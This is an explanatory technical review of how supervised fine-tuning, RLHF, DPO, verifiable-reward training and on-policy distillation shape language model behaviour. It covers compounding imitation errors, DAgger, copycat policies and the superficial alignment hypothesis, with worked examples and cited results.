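# What demonstration-based fine-tuning and preference-based training can reliably teach language models

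## How the two kinds of training change a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, which is called pretraining, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. This second stage, post-training, relies heavily on demonstrations, which are examples of good answers, and preferences, which are judgments that one answer is better than another. Developers usually train on one and then the other, so it is hard to tell from a finished assistant what each taught it. This section begins with how each changes the probabilities the model assigns to possible continuations.

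### Prediction, prefixes and sampling

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step the model has a prefix before it: the user's request, plus whatever part of the answer already exists. For each token $v$ in its vocabulary the network computes a score $z_v$, the token's logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

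The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the network again. This is sampling. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_{<2})\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_{<T})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens of the answer before it. The network's adjustable parameters are $\theta$, and the model itself is $\pi_\theta$, which the literature often calls a policy. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explicitly describe the prefix as the agent's state and the next token as its action.

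A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text in whatever way its training text makes likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that receives a question about the capital of France and continues with the same question about Germany, then Italy. This continuation is sensible because such questions often come in lists. Post-training has to make the answer, "Paris", more likely than another question.

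### Training on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual way to do this with demonstrations. In control and robotics the same idea, learning to act by predicting an expert's recorded actions, goes by the name of behavioural cloning. The developer collects a dataset $D$ of prompts with good answers and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

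where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the dataset. The loss would be zero if the model gave every demonstrated token a probability of 1.

Demonstration-based fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining. According to Lambert, it differs in its data, its use of masking, and its learning rate, which is ten to a hundred times smaller. Masking leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model takes the user's words into account without learning to write them. In a multi-turn conversation, developers can apply the loss to all of the assistant's replies or only to the last one. This choice matters because the model learns to imitate every reply the loss covers, including any poor ones early in the conversation.

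Ren and Sutherland (2024) derive the effect of a single SFT update in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. At a given prefix, the update raises the demonstrated token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is that token's current probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its own probability. SFT therefore also pushes down the alternatives, most strongly the ones the model currently favours.

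However, demonstration-based fine-tuning trains the model's predictions only at prefixes that occur in the demonstrations. During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's preceding text, even where it would have written something else. In use, it continues its own text, so its errors can compound.

### Training on preferences

Comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, since a person who could not write a good summary may still recognise the better of two. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers begin with a model that has been through SFT, sample two answers to each prompt, and ask annotators to choose. To turn the choices into a training signal they need an assumption about how choices relate to quality. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the common one, the Bradley-Terry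 model:

$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator picks $y^+$ over $y^-$, and $r(x,y)$ is a hidden score for the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If the two scores are equal, the annotator is equally likely to pick either answer. If they differ by 1, the annotator has about a 73% chance of picking the higher-scoring one. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

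Developers then train a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$, to estimate the hidden score. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the choices that annotators made, with $y^+$ now standing for the chosen answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

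Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The dataset $D$ here supplies only prompts, and the model being trained generates the answers $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model taken after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's answers. It measures how far the model has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model can't score reliably, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

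InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe became the template, was trained this way on surprisingly little data. Lambert puts it at roughly 10,000 demonstrations, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective but dispenses with the separate reward model and with sampling during training. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has a known form:

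$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is thus the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The term $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add to one, is a sum over every possible answer and in practice too expensive to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues get round it by solving for the reward:

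$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{Z(x)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

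Each update pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The push is strong when the model still ranks the pair wrongly and weak when it already separates them well. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the terms for the two answers, it can shrink while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster.

If two answers open with the same words, their contributions to the formula cancel exactly over the shared opening, and training acts only from the point where the answers first differ. Pairs that hardly differ in some respect therefore teach the model little about it. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that the chosen and rejected answers in standard preference datasets took nearly the same stances on contested topics, and that training on them barely changed the model's own stances.

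### Rewards from an automatic check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models, introduced the name. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes a version in which the reward is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and the KL penalty stays the same. The check might compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run a program against a set of tests.

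Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check instead of human preferences, so results about it are not results about preference training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) notes that this check removes both the reward model of RLHF and the pairwise comparison of DPO. Many of the experiments that compare SFT with "reinforcement learning" use RLVR, which differs from SFT in several ways at once. The model trains on its own attempts instead of someone else's answers, a test of correctness replaces reliance on the demonstrator, and failed attempts count against the behaviour that produced them. DPO on a fixed set of pairs has only something like the last of these, and it relies on an annotator's opinion to decide which answer is worse. Even if RLVR carries over to new problems better than SFT does, it remains open whether training on preference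 pairs would do the same. The tasks also differ, because RLVR needs answers that a program can check, and no program checks whether a reply was tactful.

### One step on three replies

A small calculation shows how SFT and DPO differ. Suppose a model has only three possible replies to a prompt: a good one, A, with probability 0.2; a bad one, B, with probability 0.7; and a third, C, with probability 0.1, which no annotator has seen. Each reply has its own adjustable logit.

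Take one SFT step on A with step size 1. The logit of A rises by $1-0.2=0.8$, that of B falls by 0.7 and that of C by 0.1. Now go back to the start and take one DPO step on "A over B" instead, with $\beta=1$, step size 1 and the starting model as reference. The model has not yet moved from the reference, so the weight on the update is $\sigma(0)=0.5$. The logit of A rises by 0.5, that of B falls by 0.5, and that of C stays put. Softmax then gives these probabilities:

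| Reply | At the start | After one SFT step on A | After one DPO step on "A over B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| B (bad) | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| C (never judged) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The larger movement under SFT means little, because practitioners choose the step sizes and use much larger ones for SFT than for DPO. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual learning rates as 0.00002 for SFT and 0.0000005 for DPO.

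The SFT step nearly halved the probability of B, although B appeared nowhere in the training data. Demonstrations make other replies less likely by making the one they show more likely, but only at the prefixes they contain. Real replies are sequences of tokens, and a demonstration of A includes no prefix in which the model has already written half of B, so it doesn't directly train the model on what to do from there. A preference pair does include those prefixes, since the rejected answer is part of the data, and DPO lowers the probability of each of its tokens in context.

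DPO specifies which reply to make less likely, but not where the freed probability goes. In the example, some of it went to C, which wasn't part of any comparison. Further steps would raise C's probability only slightly, to a peak just below 0.12, and it would then fall as A's rose. That later fall isn't guaranteed in large networks. Ren and Sutherland proved for a simple softmax classifier that pushing one output down sends most of the freed probability to whichever other output was already the most likely, whether good or bad.

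The example also oversimplifies by giving each reply its own score. In a neural network, all the scores depend on the same parameters, so training on one reply also changes the scores of similar replies. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a network that classifies handwritten digits. When shown a 4, it also puts extra probability on 9, because the two look alike and training on either affects both. This spillover makes generalisation possible, but it can also make training on one answer strengthen another that nobody wanted.

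Despite these differences, the two methods have some mathematics in common. DPO treats $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as an implicit reward, and the same score can be calculated for a model after SFT. With $\beta=1$, the SFT step above gives implicit rewards of about 0.92 for A, −0.58 for B and 0.02 for C, and the DPO step gives about 0.66, −0.34 and 0.16.

Wang and colleagues derive this observation formally. They start from the aim of matching an expert's behaviour while staying close to the base model, rewrite it as a search for a reward and the policy that is optimal for it, and recover the ordinary SFT loss as a special case. The result depends on using total variation distance to measure the mismatch with the expert and on a simplifying assumption about the initial reward, so it supports viewing SFT as reward learning but doesn't establish that SFT is reward learning. The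 derivation also exposes a practical weakness, which is that nothing in the SFT loss restrains drift from the base model. The term that should do so is a constant, so it disappears from the gradient. When Wang and colleagues compensated with a smaller learning rate, win rates on instruction-following tests rose by up to six percentage points, in one case from 15.6% to 21.5%.

### Whose answers the model trains on

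A training method consists of a loss and a source of answers. Zhao and colleagues argue that the source often matters more, because it determines the prefixes at which the model learns.

On-policy data are answers sampled from the current version of the model being trained. All other data are off-policy, including human demonstrations, other models' answers, and the same model's answers from before its latest updates. Work on preference training often uses "on-policy" more loosely. Lambert notes that the term may also cover answers the SFT model produced just before preference training began.

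*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) shows why the strict sense of "on-policy" is worth keeping. To train a model to reason correctly at shorter length, the researchers sampled eight answers per question, kept the correct ones within 3,500 tokens and applied a plain SFT loss to them, drawing new samples from the updated model as training went on. For comparison, they also trained on a fixed dataset built with the same sampling and filtering and covering the same number of questions. The fixed dataset did worse on a standard set of mathematics problems, and the researchers concluded that the gains come more from fresh data than from any refinement of the objective. The experiment covered only one task and one 7-billion-parameter model, but the comparison was unusually well controlled. It also shows that SFT can be on-policy, although most SFT is off-policy.

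DPO can also use either kind of pair. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, the model EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on pairs of its own answers. When it trained on pairs from another model, aya-3B, with everything else unchanged, it never gained more than 1.7 points and often stayed the same or got slightly worse. Poor data is an unlikely explanation, because aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on its own output.

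Still, a model's own answers are not always the best training data. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that Llama-3 gained more from on-policy pairs, which are built from the model's own answers, in every setting, while the smaller Phi-2 consistently gained more from off-policy pairs, which come from other sources. The paper proposes that a model must first learn preferences from outside data before it can benefit from refining its own answers. This is plausible, but the models were assigned to these stages partly on the basis of the same results that the stages are meant to explain.

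Off-model data are answers written by a model other than the one being trained. The term is narrower than "off-policy", and de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) introduced it in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* to make a distinction that "off-policy" blurs. They had a small model rewrite answers drafted by GPT-4.1, then trained the small model on its own rewrites. Most researchers would call these data off-policy, but they damaged the model's general abilities less than GPT-4.1's own rewrites did.

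Newer recipes combine features of both kinds of training. According to Lambert, several leading open models of 2026, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, finish with on-policy distillation from several specialised teachers. The student model writes the answers, and the teachers supply target probabilities for its tokens. The guidance comes from outside the student, as in a demonstration, but it applies to prefixes the student wrote itself.

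### Three tests of reliable teaching

To call a behaviour reliably taught is to make three claims, and the evidence can support one of them while contradicting another.

The behaviour should appear on new requests of the same kind as those in training. Both losses train for this most directly, but they change how often the behaviour appears, and that rate can improve a great deal and still be poor. After the SFT step in the example above, the model would still give the bad reply about four times in ten. The result also depends on how tokens are chosen. Software that always takes the most probable reply would return A every time after the SFT step and B every time after the DPO step.

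The trained behavior should also appear on requests unlike those in training, which researchers call out-of-distribution. Neither loss contains a term for these requests, so any effect on them is spillover through the shared parameters. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a 4-billion-parameter model on worked mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box, hoping it would learn to box every answer. On non-mathematical questions, it did so 10.3% of the time. The demonstrations fitted both "always box the answer" and "box the answer in mathematics", and the model learned something much closer to the narrower rule.

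A trained behaviour should also survive later training. The loss in a later round of SFT has no term that protects what an earlier round taught, and a KL penalty keeps the model near its reference only on the prompts used while the penalty is applied. De la Fuente and Conmy found that further SFT on harmless, unrelated material could erase a trained behaviour while leaving the model's capabilities intact, so a developer who then tested only general ability would have missed the change.

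## When imitation fails on the model's own mistakes

A model trained only to continue text written by other people has to continue its own text when it is used. Robotics researchers encountered this mismatch long before large language models, and in 2010 Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell proved how badly behavioural cloning can suffer from it. Other researchers have since applied the argument to language models, and some speculate that next-token prediction is fundamentally limited on long texts. The theorem is correct, but language models only partly satisfy its premises.

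### How errors compound

A learner trained to imitate an expert driver may choose a wrong action with some small probability $\epsilon$ in situations the expert encountered. A wrong action can put the car somewhere the expert never went, such as halfway onto the verge. The demonstrations don't cover that situation, so a low error rate in training doesn't limit the error rate there, and in the worst case the learner gets every remaining step wrong.

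Over $T$ steps the chance of leaving the expert's path is at most $\epsilon T$, and leaving it can spoil up to $T$ steps. Multiplying the two gives the bound

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1, $\pi$ is the learner's policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert's. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result and note that it is tight, because in some problems the cost really does grow with the square of the length.

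Suppose the learner has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step run. If it can never recover from its first mistake, step $t$ is bad with probability $1-0.99^t$, which adds up to about 37 bad steps per run on average. If it recovers immediately, the average is one bad step.

| Error rate per step | Steps | Average bad steps, no recovery | Average bad steps, immediate recovery |
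|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1% | 200 | 114 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |

Without recovery, doubling the length almost quadruples the number of bad steps at the lower error rate. At 1% the growth is slower, because most runs have already failed by step 100. The bound is uninformative in the first row because it allows all 100 steps to be bad.

Mistakes can compound even when none is as final as a crash. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the learner trains with the correct previous output as its input, as a language model does in SFT. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 mistakes.

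Departing from the demonstrations probably does less harm in text than in either example. A token that differs from the demonstrator's is often just another way of saying the same thing. Pretraining has also exposed the model to a lot of writing that contains mistakes and corrections, so a prefix missing from the fine-tuning data is seldom completely unfamiliar. How much a language model loses to compounding errors therefore depends on how well it already recovers from mistakes, which the theorem does not account for.

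### Asking the expert about the learner's situations

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The first round is ordinary behavioural cloning on the expert's runs. After that the learner acts, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. These labelled situations join the dataset, a new policy trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. With enough rounds, one of the resulting policies satisfies

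$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_N+O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations collected over $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the later cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs five steps to recover, a 1% error rate over 100 steps leads to about five bad steps.

The guarantee weakens when even the expert can't recover from a mistake, because $u$ can then be as large as $T$ and the quadratic growth returns. It also weakens if $\epsilon_N$ is larger than the error rate on the expert's own runs, which can happen because the situations the learner gets into may be harder to handle. In practice, DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game, with a human as the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

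DAgger is still imitation, because it uses no reward or comparison between better and worse actions and changes only the situations in which the expert demonstrates. The argument that errors compound is therefore a reason to vary the prefixes, but doesn't by itself favour preference-based training. The language-model counterpart of a DAgger label is a recovery demonstration, an example whose prefix already contains the unwanted pattern and which trains the model only on the text that departs from it.

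### When length stops mattering

The classical analysis takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask instead how much error remains after training on $n$ demonstrations with the log loss, which is the SFT loss. Adding log-probabilities along a sequence gives the log-probability of the whole sequence, so this loss fits the distribution of complete runs. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

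$$\text{shortfall in reward}\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length $T$ doesn't appear.

The proof uses the fact that the learner and expert follow the same path until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is therefore the same whether the run follows the expert's actions or the learner's. Training controls this chance on the expert's runs, so it also controls it on the learner's own runs, which determine performance in use. After a disagreement the learner may behave arbitrarily badly, but it can lose at most $R$.

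This is compatible with the table above. With a 1% error rate per step, about 63% of 100-step runs contain an error. Foster and colleagues show that more demonstrations reduce this share, at a rate that need not worsen as runs get longer. Once only 1% of runs contain an error, the average is at most one bad step per 100-step run, even if the model never recovers from an error.

Language models meet some of the assumptions behind this result:

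- They train with the log loss.
- A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so the set of available policies need not grow with the length of the text. With separate parameters for each step, the dependence on length would come back.
- The total reward is bounded when a task earns a single mark for a correct final answer. It isn't when every paragraph of a long document can do separate harm. $R$ then grows with the length, and so does the bound.

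But human writers don't always choose the same next word. Foster and colleagues prove that when experts vary in this way, halving the error can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If the possible reward also grows with length, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the learner can represent the expert exactly. A small model that imitates a much larger one probably can't. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that length again matters in this case. Even when the class contains a model close to the target, next-token prediction can choose one whose error, measured as a squared distance between distributions over whole texts, is larger by a factor proportional to the length. A different estimator avoids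 this in principle but is impractical to compute. Changing the per-token loss doesn't remove the problem, and the paper's lower bound also covers the losses that interactive methods such as DAgger use.

The guarantee also assumes that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as those in training, so it does not cover out-of-distribution requests.

Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly fit the theory. On a simulated walking task and an Atari game, lengthening the runs from 50 to 500 steps did little or no harm. But when they trained small transformers to close sequences of brackets in the right order, the imitator did worse as the sequences grew, even though it had the same architecture as its expert. They attribute this to the task becoming harder, and point out that the expert's weights grew with sequence length, which is a rough sign of complexity. That explanation is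 reasonable, but length and difficulty tend to rise together in ordinary writing too, so users may see quality fall with length whichever is responsible.

The same work shows that, without further assumptions about the available policies, no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on log-loss cloning in every case. DAgger can still help a great deal in particular cases. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but a wrong first action is easy to correct. DAgger solves it within a few episodes, while cloning needs a number of demonstrations that grows with the complexity of the first step. They call the construction somewhat contrived, but it shows that learning to recover from mistakes can take much less data than learning to avoid them.

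### Learning to repeat the previous action

Imitation can also fail when a policy learns to repeat the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. A policy that ignores the light and repeats the previous action predicts the expert's action correctly at all but one step, but when it drives the car itself, it keeps braking after the light turns green and never moves off.

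Wen and colleagues expect this copycat problem when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the learner can infer the previous action from its observations. They tested this on six simulated robots by training a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. On all six, the cloned policies were more predictable than the experts. For the humanoid robot, the prediction error was 0.693 on the expert's runs and 0.018 on the clone's. Some cloned "half-cheetah" robots never started moving, and a walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same action. Clones that were more predictable relative to their experts tended to earn less reward.

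In the cases Wen and colleagues review, giving the learner a longer history improved its predictions on held-out demonstrations but made its actual performance worse, so the usual test for overfitting doesn't detect the problem.

The copycat can have a low loss even though it ignores the light. Suppose a demonstration has 100 predictions, one of them at a switch in action, and the copycat gives a 99% probability to repeating the last action. Its average loss is about 0.056 per step, against 0.69 for a coin flip. In use, it would wait 100 steps on average before moving off, whatever the colour of the light. A policy that used the light's colour would have an even lower loss, so with enough data and a learner able to represent that policy, log loss should favour it. But the two policies' predictions differ much only at the switch, and a limited dataset may contain few switches.

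Wen and colleagues reduce the policy's copying of previous actions without collecting new data from the learner. They train an adversary network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and penalise the policy for whatever the adversary can recover beyond what the next action already reveals. This improved performance on a variety of tasks, so clean demonstrations held enough information to reduce the copying once the training objective discouraged it.

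A language model receives every earlier token as input, so it can always recover its previous actions, and much of the text it learns from continues as it began. Both conditions for copycat behaviour are therefore present. However, earlier tokens are also evidence about what should follow, so copying is often right. Wen and colleagues' experiments suggest that copycat behaviour might explain repetition loops, in which a model repeats a span of text until it reaches its length limit, and cases where a model repeats a wrong earlier answer. The experiments don't test this hypothesis, because they contain no language.

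### Drift in fine-tuned language models

In language modeling, exposure bias is the mismatch between training a model to continue real text and having it continue its own. In 2019, Braverman and colleagues looked for its effects by measuring models' uncertainty about each successive token they generated. Average uncertainty rose as the generated text got longer, even in models that predicted real text well. It would have stayed level if that text had the same statistics as real text.

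Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, measured drift in a model after SFT. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on programming questions with reference solutions, then sampled new solutions from it. They ran both the samples and the reference through a frozen copy of the original model and measured the squared distance between the average internal activations for the samples and those for the reference. The distance grew as the solutions got longer.

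Some of that growth would appear even in a perfect model. Valid solutions to the same question differ, and the variation in their activations grows with length, so any single reference is some distance from the average. This variation doesn't depend on the model being tested, so it cancels when two models are compared at the same length. Jelassi and colleagues' method, energy-based fine-tuning, samples eight-token continuations from the model and trains the model to reduce the distance directly. The resulting model scored better than the SFT model at every length, and its advantage grew on longer solutions, so at least part of the drift under SFT was avoidable.

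The link between drift and quality is weaker. These are the best results for each method on the programming questions:

| Training | Distance from reference (lower is closer) | Accuracy on coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.361 | 48.4% |
| SFT | 0.315 | 48.3% |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 0.258 | 54.8% |
| RLVR | 0.442 | 53.5% |

SFT brought the model closer to the reference solutions without making it more accurate. RLVR, which trains on the model's own attempts, moved it further away but raised accuracy by about five points. Training on the model's own text evidently doesn't prevent drift unless the training signal rewards staying close to the demonstrations, and a program can be correct without resembling the reference. On raw code without questions, SFT and energy-based fine-tuning left the model at almost the same distance (0.321 and 0.320), but accuracy was 50.4%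 with SFT and 54.8% with energy-based fine-tuning. These measurements are good evidence that outputs drift after SFT, but much weaker evidence that drift causes wrong answers.

### On-policy distillation

DAgger's closest descendant in current language-model training is on-policy distillation, with a teacher model as the expert and the student's own prefixes as the situations. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, sets out the loss. The student samples a batch of answers, and if $S$ is the collection of all the prefixes in them, the loss is

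$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of next-token probabilities are. Unlike DAgger, which keeps everything it has collected, this version draws a fresh batch of answers at every step.

The teacher's guidance is also much more detailed than a reward. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a student that wrongly answers 21 to an arithmetic problem. Reinforcement learning makes the whole attempt less likely, but doesn't show whether the mistake was in the order of operations or in the arithmetic. A teacher that scores every token can show where the mistake occurred.

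Comparisons of on-policy distillation with SFT often change both who writes the prefixes and whether the teacher's solutions are filtered, because developers usually filter them for correctness before SFT, whereas on-policy distillation passes on whatever the teacher would do. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the prefixes in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* by varying who wrote them while holding the loss fixed. They trained a student with 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics, using teachers with 4 and 8 billion, and repeated the comparison with two losses. The first loss weights disagreements between student and teacher by the teacher's probabilities, and on student prefixes it amounts to DAgger with the teacher's full probabilities as labels. The second weights them by the student's probabilities and works like reinforcement learning with a reward at every token.

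Training on prefixes written by the student rather than the teacher raised average accuracy by 1.80 points overall, and by 3.55 points when training covered answers of up to 4,096 tokens. Half of the comparisons used only 128 tokens, and these averages imply a gain of about 0.05 points there. This difference is consistent with compounding errors, because the student has had little chance to diverge from the teacher early in an answer. However, the share of problems that the student solved at least once in several attempts rose by about 1.3 points in the 128-token setting, so student prefixes may do more than reduce compounding errors.

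Teacher prefixes, however, need to be generated only once. With the teacher's probabilities also stored, a student trained on these prefixes reached 38–40% on a standard set of mathematics problems using far less computation than student prefixes required. Separately, when the student was trained on long answers with the student-weighted loss, its outputs lost almost all their variety and often ran towards the length limit. This happened with both teacher and student prefixes, so on-policy training did not prevent it.

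DAgger works only if the expert knows what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and a teacher model may not. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation*, found that a teacher's guidance can become noisy or misleading on prefixes it would rarely produce itself, and can even push the student into repetition. They instead sample from a blend of the student's and the teacher's probabilities, which keeps the prefixes closer to ones the teacher can handle. Ross and colleagues similarly allowed the expert to take some of the actions during DAgger's data collection, because an early learner reaches situations that a better one would never meet.

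It is also unclear how recent the student's answers need to be. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that generating new answers throughout training is often unnecessary, and can hurt when the student and teacher are poorly matched. In the experiment on shorter reasoning described earlier, fresh samples worked better than a fixed set, but that model learned from its own filtered answers, without a teacher. With a teacher, a fixed set of the student's early answers may already contain most of the mistakes worth correcting. The 2026 paper suggests checking how much the student's and teacher's predictions overlap before training to decide whether to keep sampling.

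## Which stage sets a model's style, values and character

Researchers test which stage of training gives an assistant its tone, opinions and habits by stopping training partway, or by changing one stage and holding the others fixed. Most of the evidence suggests that SFT sets these traits by acting on tendencies the model acquired in pretraining. But the example answers in SFT now often come from another model, so some of what SFT teaches may have originated in that model's training.

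### How much a thousand examples can do

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 varied prompts with answers in a uniform style, and did no preference training.

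Human judges compared answers to 300 test prompts and found the model's at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. Judges also tended to prefer it to the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written instructions and answers. The style carried over fairly well to unfamiliar kinds of request. The researchers rated 45% of 20 such answers excellent and 20% failures, compared with 50% and 12% in a random sample of 50 answers. The model was less consistent on safety, responding safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent after training on 13 examples of declining a harmful request.

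Human preference is a weak test of ability, though. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The mathematics copy solved 46.5% of the test problems and the LIMA copy solved 14.7%. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's judging instructions, preferred the LIMA copy's answers to the same problems 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's answers 0.24% of the time. A judge can evidently prefer an answer for its form and overlook that it is wrong. This weakens LIMA's evidence about abilities much more than its evidence about style.

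Raghavendra and colleagues also trained models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. If $b$ were 10, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.26. The curve has no plateau, although accuracy must of course stop at 100%. When the researchers sorted the wrong answers by type of error, most of the improvement in formatting had come within the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set.

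This is good evidence against the idea that a few examples exhaust what fine-tuning can do. It's weaker evidence against the idea that the abilities come from pretraining, because extra examples might just make an existing ability easier to use. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, separate the two ideas by asking how much information a model needs in order to reach a given score:

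$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

Here $P$ is a program that can use the model's weights $\theta$, and $C$ is the length of the shortest such program that scores at least $\delta$ on task $T$. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of changes to the weights. Nobody can compute $C$ exactly, but the length of any program that reaches this score is an upper bound.

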